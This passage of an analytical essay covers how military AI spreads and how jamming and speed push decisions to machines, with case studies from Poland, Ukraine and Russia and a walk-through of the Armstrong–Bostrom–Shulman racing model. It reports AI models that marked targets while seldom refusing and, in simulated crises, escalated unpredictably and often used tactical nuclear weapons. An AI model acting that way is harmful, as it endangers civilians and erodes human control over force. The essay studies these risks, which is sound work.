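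Poland signed a contract for Maven on 27 November 2026. It costs about $300 million over five years, or roughly a thousandth of Poland's defence budget each year, so cost was hardly an obstacle. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* reports that three years of testing, talks and exercises preceded the contract, and that every branch of the Polish forces will have access.

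The Polish government has tried to limit its dependence on Palantir. According to Fakti.bg's *Poland signs $300 million deal with Palantir*, the Polish forces will hold all the encryption keys, servers and data, and Palantir will have no remote access. These terms should make it hard for outsiders to read Polish data or switch the system off, but Poland could still lose repairs, updates and newer AI models if the US government tells Palantir to stop supplying them.

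UNN's *Poland has signed an agreement with Palantir on using AI for defense* (2026) describes European governments as choosing between proven American software now and European alternatives later. Some have chosen to wait. The Dutch army wants a European alternative by 2028. The newspaper El País reported that Spain would let a military intelligence contract with Palantir expire, and the Danish news site Altinget reported that Denmark's army had received orders to stop talks about Maven, according to VietNamNet's *Ba Lan đặt cược vào công nghệ AI chiến trường của Mỹ*. Companies such as Helsing in Germany and Thales in France are offering rival products. These governments object mainly to an American supplier, so their decisions are weak evidence that capable states will do without targeting software altogether.

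States also buy AI inside weapons. From the 1990s Israel exported the Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for enemy radars and dives into them without further orders, to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, among others. In October 2025 Poland announced a letter of intent with the American company Anduril to produce up to 10,000 Altius and Barracuda drones in Poland, according to ABC Color's *Polonia y Palantir firman acuerdo para el uso de IA en ciberseguridad* (2025). The letter does not commit Poland to buy them. How much the drones will do without an operator depends largely on their software.

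### Adapting a published model

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. An armed force can copy one onto servers with no internet connection and link it to the force's manuals and reports, so that the model looks up relevant passages before it answers. If that isn't enough, engineers can train the model further on examples of the work they want, such as good summaries of patrol reports. They then need to test it on examples it has not seen.

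Most armies can obtain the hardware to run a large AI model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Engineers can compress each parameter to half a byte, with some loss of accuracy, so that the model takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a single professional graphics card. A trillion-parameter model compressed the same way would still need 500 gigabytes, or about one server with eight data-centre chips. Serving thousands of users would require many such servers, and a small drone can carry only a far smaller model.

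Suitable data are harder to get than hardware. A published language model is trained on public text but not on a force's secret reports. A program that recognises vehicles needs thousands of labelled pictures of the enemy's equipment, taken from the right height and in different weather, with some showing it camouflaged.

Armed forces rarely publish details of how they use AI models built by companies. In one of the better-documented cases, Chinese military researchers built a tool called ChatBIT from Llama, a model published by the American company Meta, and trained it on about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta's terms prohibited military use at the time, but the company had no practical way to enforce them once the researchers had a copy. France is not among the leading military users of AI, but its defence ministry announced an agreement in January 2026 to use models from the French company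 Mistral on infrastructure under French control. Mistral publishes the parameters of many of its models.

Published estimates from 2024 and 2025 put the best open-weight models between three months and a little over a year behind the best closed ones. That delay matters less to an army that takes two years to approve new software than to one that can install a new model in a week. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, expects smaller countries to compete better at applying AI than at building the most advanced models. She argues that if investors lose patience with the cost of those models, attention may shift to cheaper open-source ones that are good enough.

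This route is least reliable when an army uses a general model for targeting. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that in simulated tests by the start-up Vals, models from several companies, including DeepSeek, marked targets in drone and satellite images and seldom refused. Marking targets when asked doesn't show that a model can tell a barracks from a school.

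### Learning from a partner at war

Some knowledge is hard to buy or download, such as how to keep a drone working when the enemy tries to jam it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that the war in Ukraine has turned China, Russia, Iran and North Korea into a community that exchanges such lessons. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to build Iranian Shahed-type drones at a factory zone in Russia. Iran learns from how its designs perform in Ukraine and applies the lessons to weapons it gives the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

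This is good evidence of cooperation on drones but much weaker evidence of cooperation on AI. Workers who assemble Shaheds learn to build an airframe but may learn nothing about the software. Kempkey and colleagues' clearest AI example is the Russian Lancet, a loitering munition that can recognise targets in the last part of its flight. It does so with modules made by the American company Nvidia, so Russia got that part of the technology from the commercial market.

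North Korea's new torpedo shows how hard it is to tell what technology a state has received from a partner. In October 2026 state media claimed that the torpedo, the Zam-2.0, used AI to detect targets and guide itself, and had gone through more than 180 rounds of tests in five years. Yeni Şafak's *North Korea tests AI-assisted torpedo system* quotes one South Korean analyst who thought AI might help the torpedo ignore decoys, and another who doubted that North Korea could make such a fast torpedo quiet enough. Analysts suspect that Russia is helping North Korea with its weapons in return for troops, but nobody has shown that Russia supplied this software.

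North Korea announced another test on 9 November and said its navy would deploy the weapon in early 2027. It gave no specifications, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea tests new torpedo, eyes early 2027 deployment* (2026). Vesti.bg's *Северна Корея тества ново високоскоростно торпедо, предвидено за въоръжение през 2027 г* (2026) quotes the specialist outlet NK News as noting that North Korea had published no photographs of it. The claim that the torpedo uses AI is therefore unconfirmed. Even if it is true, it may not mean much, because torpedoes have homed in on the sound of ships since the Second World War.

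Western states are learning from Ukraine too. On 24 August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train its own systems on battlefield data. In return, Ukraine gets help from British researchers and companies, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). This transfers AI more directly than anything known about the North Korean torpedo, because it provides battlefield data, which an army is still short of after downloading a model.

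Such data are less useful the more the next war differs from the one they describe. A program trained to find Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields may be of little use against ships in the North Atlantic. Enemies also change their camouflage and tactics, so Britain will need a steady supply of new data, which Ukraine can cut off.

### Building at home

Governments worried about depending on foreigners often speak of "sovereign AI". *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes this as a strategy that lets a country influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests. Bego reports that the fear of dependence is leading more countries to develop their own AI, even when it costs more or works less well. She names the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine as places with growing industries in AI for both civilian and military use. She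 acknowledges that her forecast of many competing AI powers is speculative, and she does not assess how useful any of these systems are in battle.

Israel has combined its civilian and military AI aims to an unusual degree. According to Chatham House, Israel's investment in military robotics and autonomous warfare is part of the country's sovereign AI strategy. Chatham House considers it unrealistic for Britain to build AI entirely at home, for practical and economic reasons. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly concludes that middle powers in general cannot match the United States or China at every stage from chips to finished programs.

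Poland's cyber forces are developing two systems, AIRON and NEFRYT, that could eventually replace Palantir's Maven software. The defence minister said that Poland prefers Polish products but had nothing comparable to Maven, so it bought the American system while it continues to develop its own. Maven will have served as a stopgap if AIRON and NEFRYT are ready when the contract ends in 2031, but if they are not, five years of training and data will have made it harder to replace.

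A state that writes its own software may still rely on foreign services to run it. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, notes that Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection in 2022 on the way to attack Russian ships in Crimea, because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's satellite service there. In March 2025, the US government paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and suspended Ukrainian access to a platform for commercial satellite images.

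### Chips and drone parts

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. These controls make it more expensive to train large models and to run them for many users. They do much less to stop a state using a small model, which needs only a few chips and can run on older ones. Russia obtained the Nvidia modules in its Lancet drones despite sanctions. These modules are small computers made for robots and cameras, and they are much harder to trace than a shipment of servers for a data centre.

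The US government can also restrict the models themselves. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) reports that the US temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which alarmed European governments. A government can do this only while a model runs on computers controlled by that government or a company it regulates, because it can't recall a model's parameters once they are published.

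China has influence over the spread of military AI because drone makers elsewhere depend on its parts. It tightened export rules on drones and some of their components in 2023 and 2024, but its parts still reach both Russia and Ukraine. If China cut off one side in a war, that side might have too few drones to use even excellent targeting software.

### Companies that refuse

Private companies play a dominant role in developing military AI and sometimes use it themselves, according to SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026). A company's refusal could therefore slow adoption, but when Google left Project Maven in 2018, Palantir took over the work. Google also published principles that year that ruled out AI for weapons, but removed that passage in February 2025.

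Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but talks about wider use of Claude broke down that September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted access, and Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the military should make operational decisions but that current AI was too unreliable for such weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The label, normally associated with foreign adversaries, bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

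Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which considered different legal powers. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but that the government could not punish Anthropic with a wider campaign against its business (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work that the contract allowed (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

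Anthropic asked the Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The Pentagon's ban was still in force then.

Neither refusal stopped the American military from using AI, because other companies were willing to take the work. A smaller state with only one possible supplier would be in a weaker position. The appeals court's reasoning may also worry foreign buyers. If the Pentagon can't be sure what limits an American company will build into its models, the Polish or British army has even less reason to feel sure.

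### Armed groups

Armed groups have adopted drones quickly, but there is little evidence that they have adopted military AI. Kempkey and colleagues report that Mexican cartels carried out only 5 drone attacks in 2020 but 107 the next year and 233 in 2022. In the first six months of 2023 alone there were 260. People linked to cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, but those reports came in 2025, so such training can't explain the earlier growth. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, but not AI knowledge, has spread from war zones so far.

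A cartel also has less reason than an army to let a drone guide itself. A drone that recognises its target is most useful when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and many of a cartel's victims have no jammers. This could change if police forces buy them. A group that wanted such a drone could try to get it from a friendly state, as Hezbollah and the Houthis have done with other drones, or fit a commercial module to a drone itself. It would still need suitable images and someone who could make the software work outside a laboratory.

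### Which forms spread easily

| Form of AI | What a user needs | How far it is likely to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Language models for reports and plans | A downloaded model, a few servers and staff who check the results | Nearly every state with a modern army |
| Target recognition in small drones | Cheap chips, labelled images and drone parts, many of them Chinese | Many states, and perhaps some armed groups |
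| Targeting software such as Maven | A willing supplier, trained staff, and sensors to provide the data | Rich states and the supplier's allies |
| The most advanced models | Data centres that cost billions of dollars, or permission to use someone else's | A few states and companies, and those they admit |

The software spreads more easily than the sources of data that make it useful. A state that buys Maven does not get the satellites, aircraft and spies that supply the American version with data, so two armies with the same software could differ greatly in what they can find and hit.

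Access to the most advanced systems can also end suddenly, whereas a state can keep a downloaded model for as long as its computers work. If Poland lost Palantir's support, its forces would be slower and less well informed, but they could still use language models for staff work and simple guidance software for drones.

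## How jamming and speed move decisions from people to machines

Battleships can be taken to extremes with bigger guns, and nuclear arsenals with more warheads. Software has no obvious size, so the extreme for military AI is more likely to be handing machines the decision to attack, which people made before. Jamming pushes armed forces towards this by cutting the link between a weapon and its operator, and speed does so when an attack arrives too fast for a person to respond.

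### From remote control to self-targeting

A Ukrainian specialist interviewed in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) described autonomy as a set of separate abilities. A drone has to navigate to an area, detect an object, identify it, track it if it moves, decide to attack and carry out the attack. Engineers can automate any one of these and leave the rest to a pilot. Who chooses the target, and when, matters most for delegation.

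| Step | What the person does | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Steers by video until the drone hits | Keeps the drone stable | Most small attack drones in Ukraine |
| Guidance onto a chosen target | Picks the target on a screen and hands over control | Follows the target and steers into it | The Bumblebee drone |
| Approval | Permits or refuses the attack | Finds and tracks the target | A British test swarm |
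| Self-targeting | Chooses an area and the kinds of object to attack | Finds a target there and attacks it | The Israeli Harpy and, reportedly, some Russian Molniya drones |

The British swarm had eight small drones, according to the Kyiv news site Izvestia, which cites The Telegraph. In a trial in Wales, two of them scouted ahead while the others tracked a mock armoured column. An operator then approved a simulated bombing.

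If a person must approve a strike, the weapon needs a working link at the last moment, when jamming is often worst. If the pilot chooses the target and the weapon then guides itself onto it, the link is needed only until the pilot has chosen. A force that expects heavy jamming therefore has to let people choose targets early or let the machine choose them.

### Jamming in Ukraine

A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera and sending commands back by radio. A jammer drowns these signals in noise. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul* describes how a Ukrainian pilot known as Lipa got round this in the Kharkiv region. Another pilot had sent two ordinary drones against a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses, but jamming stopped both. Lipa then flew a Bumblebee, made by a company run by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. He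 selected the target, pressed a button and lost contact with the drone on the approach, but it corrected its own course and hit the building. The maker says Bumblebees have flown more than 1,000 combat missions.

Ukrainian interceptors that hunt Russian Shahed drones work in much the same way. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that an operator locks on to the target and the interceptor then flies to it by itself, despite jamming and bad weather.

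Jamming also affects satellite navigation. Russia's V2U attack drone finds its way by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia chose this method because Ukraine jams satellite signals so effectively, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed defence technology cluster, announced the results of their first large trial of automatic guidance. In the test, described in Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A company passed if its drones hit the target at least twice in three attempts, and six of the seven companies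 passed.

The test was fairly easy to pass. A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, and six passes out of seven is about the expected result if every drone hit three times in four. The published conditions also don't mention jamming, smoke or camouflage, so the hit rate in battle could be much lower.

The ministry says that hits with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the start of the year and that its forces use more than 70 models of such systems. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) adds that over 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones. The tenfold rise has no stated starting number. The specialist LB.ua interviewed said the use of autonomous drones had also risen tenfold, in six months. If both figures are right, hits rose because there were more flights, and each flight is about as likely to succeed as before. But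 he may have been loosely repeating the ministry's figure.

Drones that guide themselves at the end of their flight are probably still a small share of the total. A Pentagon official expects Ukraine to make 6 to 7 million small attack drones in 2026, according to NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте*. Even 100,000 self-guiding drones would be less than 2% of that year's production.

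Cost is one reason not to put AI on every drone. The Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that Russia uses in several weapons, starts at $249, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. A drone that can destroy a tank costs $400 to $1,000, so adding the cheapest Orin would raise its price by between a quarter and three-fifths. Putting one on each of six million drones would cost about $1.5 billion. Cheaper chips can handle simple guidance, but finding and identifying targets takes more computing power.

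Both armies also fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries video and commands that a radio jammer can't disrupt, so the pilot can steer until impact instead of handing control to the machine. But the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

### The strike at Zaporizhzhia

The best public evidence that a self-targeting drone has killed people comes from Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men.

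Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into why Ukrainian experts believe nobody was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras and Jetson Orin computers in the drones, but no antennas for contacting a pilot. The computers were not encrypted, so the investigators could see the stored terrain pictures and code showing what kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

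People had apparently sent the drone to the petrol station, and its software then probably picked out the propane tanks there. Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. If this account is right, the explosion killed three people whom the software had not targeted.

The evidence for self-targeting has gaps. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without an antenna might simply be following a programmed route, so the case depends heavily on the code. The people who interpreted the code were Ukrainian and have an interest in the result. Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the reporters' photographs were its products, but those computers came from two other drones that had failed to explode. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings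 are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians. Self-targeting is probably the right explanation, but an independent examination of the code would make it much more certain.

Ukraine has gone in the same direction. Mykhailo Fedorov, its defence minister until this summer, said Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea. He also said Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in "autonomous mode" as early as 2024. That phrase could mean that a pilot chose the target and the drone finished the attack, which would be a much smaller step than full autonomy.

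Zaporizhzhia has put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting. People there have also propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

### How much still needs a pilot

Nearly all drone fighting still depends on pilots. Meduza reports that both armies have used machine vision on a large scale only at the end of an attack, after an operator has picked the target. Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци* (2026) says AI in Ukrainian weapons is at an early stage and is most useful for helping pilots notice things such as a camouflaged tank in a forest. The specialist LB.ua interviewed said it was hard to call Russia's use of AI weapons widespread yet, but he expects Russia to expand production very quickly once it has a reliable design.

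Fedorov claims that drones cause about 95% of Russian losses along the front. Most of those drones had pilots, so even if the true share is lower, remote control remains very effective despite years of jamming.

A shortage of human attention may do more than jamming to move decisions from people to machines. Expert, a Russian business magazine, points out that the more drones one operator handles, the more often he has to leave a decision to the software on board. A pilot can choose a target carefully for one drone, but not for twenty that arrive together.

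### Automatic defences and the Patriot deaths

Since the 1980s, warship crews have been able to switch their defences to automatic because missiles can leave them so little time to react. A missile that skims the waves may come over the radar horizon less than 30 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, it arrives in about a minute and a half, and at three times that speed, in half a minute. Several missiles may also come at once from different directions.

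The crew still decides when to switch the system on, and very few harmless things fly straight at a warship that fast. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, told Rodriguez that armed forces have seldom used these automatic modes in conflicts. Their long history is therefore weaker evidence about their safety than it seems.

The Patriot, an American air and missile defense system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March it classified a British Tornado jet returning from a mission as a radar-homing missile. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet. Ten days later, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

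A person approved the shot at the Tornado, so it was formally a human decision. But Expert reports that John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied such cases, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. A force can therefore slide from human approval to machine targeting without changing its software, if operators lack the time or knowledge to question the system's output.

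### Flash crashes and flash wars

Scharre fears that autonomous weapons on both sides could start reacting to each other. He compares this with high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within milliseconds. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share index fell by about 9%, mostly within a few minutes, and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Programs had responded to each other's sales faster than people could understand what was happening. In a "flash war", a border incident might similarly set off strikes and counterstrikes before any government had decided to fight.

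Stock exchanges limit this danger with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. In 2010 a five-second pause in one important futures market helped prices recover. Scharre sees no good way to do the same in war.

Circuit breakers work because an exchange can stop every trader at once. No authority can do that to two states at war, and a state that paused alone would risk being hit while it waited. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, as they did in 2010, but a missile strike can't be undone. Jamming makes the problem worse, because a jammed drone can't receive an order to stop.

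A flash war on land would still be much slower than a flash crash, because drones have to fly to their targets and armies run out of ammunition. Scharre expects people to hand decisions to machines fastest in cyberwar, where attacks don't depend on moving equipment. Even there, people have so far done much of the work of adapting attacks. The Conficker worm, which spread across the internet in several versions, changed because its creators rewrote it.

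### Language models in simulated crises

Pressure to decide quickly could also tempt leaders to ask a language model for advice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in simulated games. In each game, eight copies of one model each ran an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Another model described the results of those actions. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

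All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms against each other. With no initial crisis, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks were rare, and the model most likely to launch them was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models, setting GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave in to its opponent. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to compliance.

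Neither experiment shows what a model would do with real weapons. A model in a game writes text about a fictional crisis, and it may imitate the novels and strategy books in its training data. The available actions also affect the result, since a player offered many ways to escalate may try some. Without human players in the same games for comparison, a 95% rate doesn't show that models are more aggressive than people, who also fire nuclear weapons in war games.

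The results are more relevant to advice than to command. An officer in a hurry who asks a model for options gets the same sort of text that these games produced. If the model consistently leaves out concessions, the officer may not consider them.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

The strongest argument for AI in nuclear warning is that it could give leaders more time. Software can search satellite images for missile launchers on the move and compare reports from many sensors faster than any human staff could. Scharre also thinks better surveillance might make it harder to hide preparations for a surprise attack, as when American intelligence saw Russia getting ready to invade Ukraine.

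But a warning is useful only if leaders can judge whether to believe it. Scharre gives the example of a system that reports a 70% chance of attack. Leaders would want to know why, but the system's explanation might not reflect how it reached that number. They would also be unable to check the system's accuracy, a problem the Soviet VRYAN model also had.

AI could also weaken the usual protection against false alarms, which is to check one kind of sensor against another. Suppose satellites and ground radars each give a false alarm one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons. Both would do so on the same day only about once in a million days. But if one program interprets the data from both, a single error could produce both false alarms at once, perhaps as often as one day in a thousand. Expert describes the same danger in targeting, where several recommendations that depend on one wrong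 record can look like independent confirmation.

A state might also let a machine decide when to fire in order to make a threat more convincing. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* recounts a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 fire automatically at any Soviet ship that crosses the line. If the Soviets had believed this, they would have known that only they could prevent a clash. But Moscow might have suspected a bluff, so the Americans would have had to prove that the system was real.

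States with missile submarines should face the least pressure to delegate a nuclear launch decision to machines. A state with a few missiles in known places faces more pressure, and it is also likely to have poorer sensors and less experience with false alarms.

### Whether delegation is forced

Commanders have their own reasons to keep people in charge. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. He expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term. According to Dnes.bg, some Ukrainian commanders also distrusted Fedorov's plans for a robot war, which they thought had little to do with the muddy trenches where their soldiers were fighting.

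The law also gives commanders reason for caution. They must distinguish civilians from fighters and may have to answer for an unlawful attack, whereas a machine can't stand trial. TV3.lt reports that 163 states voted at the United Nations for talks on stricter rules.

Judgement may be the most lasting reason to keep people in control of war. Scharre thinks they should probably stay in control even if AI becomes better at the thinking involved. A leader who wants to end a war has to understand what the enemy fears and be able to stop his own forces. Faster weapons don't help him understand the enemy, and they may make his own forces harder to stop.

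Militaries have therefore delegated most to machines where targets are easy to recognise and mistakes seem least likely to hurt the wrong people. Ships' defences fire at incoming missiles, the Harpy attacks radars, and Ukraine tested its autonomous system on fuel stores and equipment. Humans still make most decisions to attack people, although what Fedorov claimed about 2024 may be an exception.

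Jamming comes close to forcing armies to automate the last part of a drone's flight, and fast missiles do force ships to have automatic defences. Neither forces an army to let drones choose their own targets on land, because a pilot can often choose the target before the radio link fails, or control the drone through a fibre-optic cable instead. If self-targeting drones regularly did better than drones whose pilots picked the target, that would be good evidence of such pressure, but Ukraine's published figures don't separate the two.

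An army's tolerance for mistakes also affects how soon it delegates decisions to machines. Russia and Ukraine both face heavy jamming, but the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia looked for targets in a city full of civilians. The specialist interviewed by LB.ua said that the Russians don't care whom they hit, though he is hardly neutral. An army that accepts such errors can field unreliable software years before one that doesn't.

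The more careful side may then feel it has to follow. In Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son*, Fedorov argues that Ukraine must field autonomous weapons before Russia does and regulate them later. Like Nicholson's memorandum on the Seistan railway, his argument leaves out the possibility that neither side goes ahead. The omission is easier to excuse in a country under attack, but it means that fear of a faster rival could lead to self-targeting weapons before anyone knows whether they win battles.

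## Whether the competition is an arms race, and what racing does to risk

Fedorov's advice to field autonomous weapons first and regulate them later is typical of governments that believe they are in an arms race. Scholars use the term more narrowly than politicians do.

### What the budgets show

In 1979 Michael Wallace defined an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at the same time, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic forces. The states also had to be roughly comparable in strength, with closely linked foreign and defence policies. He put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and said that in an arms race it exceeds 10% and may reach 25%.

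Scharre applies this definition in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. He accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about strength and policy, but he thinks military AI does not meet the condition about spending. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion for AI research and development in the American defence budget for fiscal 2020, or roughly 0.7% of the total. In October 2025 Scharre told Rodriguez that the share was about 1%. That figure also came from Bloomberg and was already a couple of years old. There was no official figure because the Pentagon could not say how much it spent on AI.

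American spending has risen since then. Press reports put spending on AI and autonomy at $13.4 billion in the fiscal 2026 budget, about 1.3% of the roughly $1 trillion defence total. They also describe a request of about $29.5 billion for AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027, about 2% of the roughly $1.5 trillion President Trump asked for. Scharre's 1% is therefore somewhat out of date, but AI is still a small share of the defence budget.

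It is harder to say how fast the AI share is growing, because the available figures cover different things. The $5 billion figure covers research on AI, the $13.4 billion figure from six years later includes whole drones with their engines and airframes, and the 2027 request is for things like data centres. Comparing the first two figures would give growth of about 18% a year, well above Wallace's threshold, but that threshold applies to all military spending. Spending on almost any new technology also grows quickly at first because it starts from so little.

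Total American spending comes closer to meeting the definition. A 50% increase in one year would far exceed 10%, if Congress approved it. AI would account for little of that increase. Even if all $29.5 billion were new money, it would make up only about 6%.

China does not publish its spending on military AI. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021 that its armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI equipment. Their colleagues later collected thousands of contract notices, which show widespread buying but don't give total spending. China's official defence budget has grown by about 7% a year recently, which is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for abnormal growth. His definition of an arms race requires abnormal growth on both sides, so the published figures do not show one, in AI or in general, though China's secrecy makes that conclusion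 less certain.

Wallace's definition suits battleships better than software. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so two states could respond sharply to each other's software while spending very little. Scharre partly allows for this by borrowing a looser meaning from biology, in which predators and prey evolve to outrun each other and neither gains. He thinks armed forces could enter this kind of arms race over speed.

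For now he prefers the term "adoption competition". He told Rodriguez that the best American AI companies might be six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones, but that the US military is at least five years behind the companies, and perhaps ten. So a lead of a few months matters little in battle, and the advantage goes to whichever force learns to use the technology first.

### Haste and accidents

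Competition can make weapons less safe even if it isn't an arms race. Scharre worries that armed forces will skip tests to field AI before a rival does. They already tolerate many accidents, which caused nearly 32% of American military deaths between 2006 and 2020.

His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people. Its managers were behind schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous pattern of airflow around the rotors. That airflow later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, and armed forces would face many deadlines even without a foreign rival. The Osprey therefore shows that haste is dangerous, but not that foreign rivals are the main cause of haste.

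### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known mathematical account of how rivalry reduces safety. It models a race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

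A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that ability matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because a rival's AI would also have worked with probability *s*. The team therefore gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

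*s* = μ/(*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

When μ and the enmity *e* both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, so its own lack of precautions is less likely to cause a disaster. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk with two teams and reduces it to 60% with five.

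Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table uses their formulas with *e* = 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These races are more dangerous when teams know how strong they and their rivals are than when they know neither. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead.

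These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for any real race. The rise from 50% to 80% also assumes that teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is extreme even for enemies. The model assumes that the race has one winner, that the team with the best score always wins, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that the disaster hurts everyone equally. In the model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another afterwards.

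Few of these assumptions fit battlefield AI. Several armies can have good targeting software at once, a state that comes second can copy the first, and a drone that misidentifies a target kills people near that target. The model fits better if one AI system could give its owner lasting control over everyone else.

### Newer models

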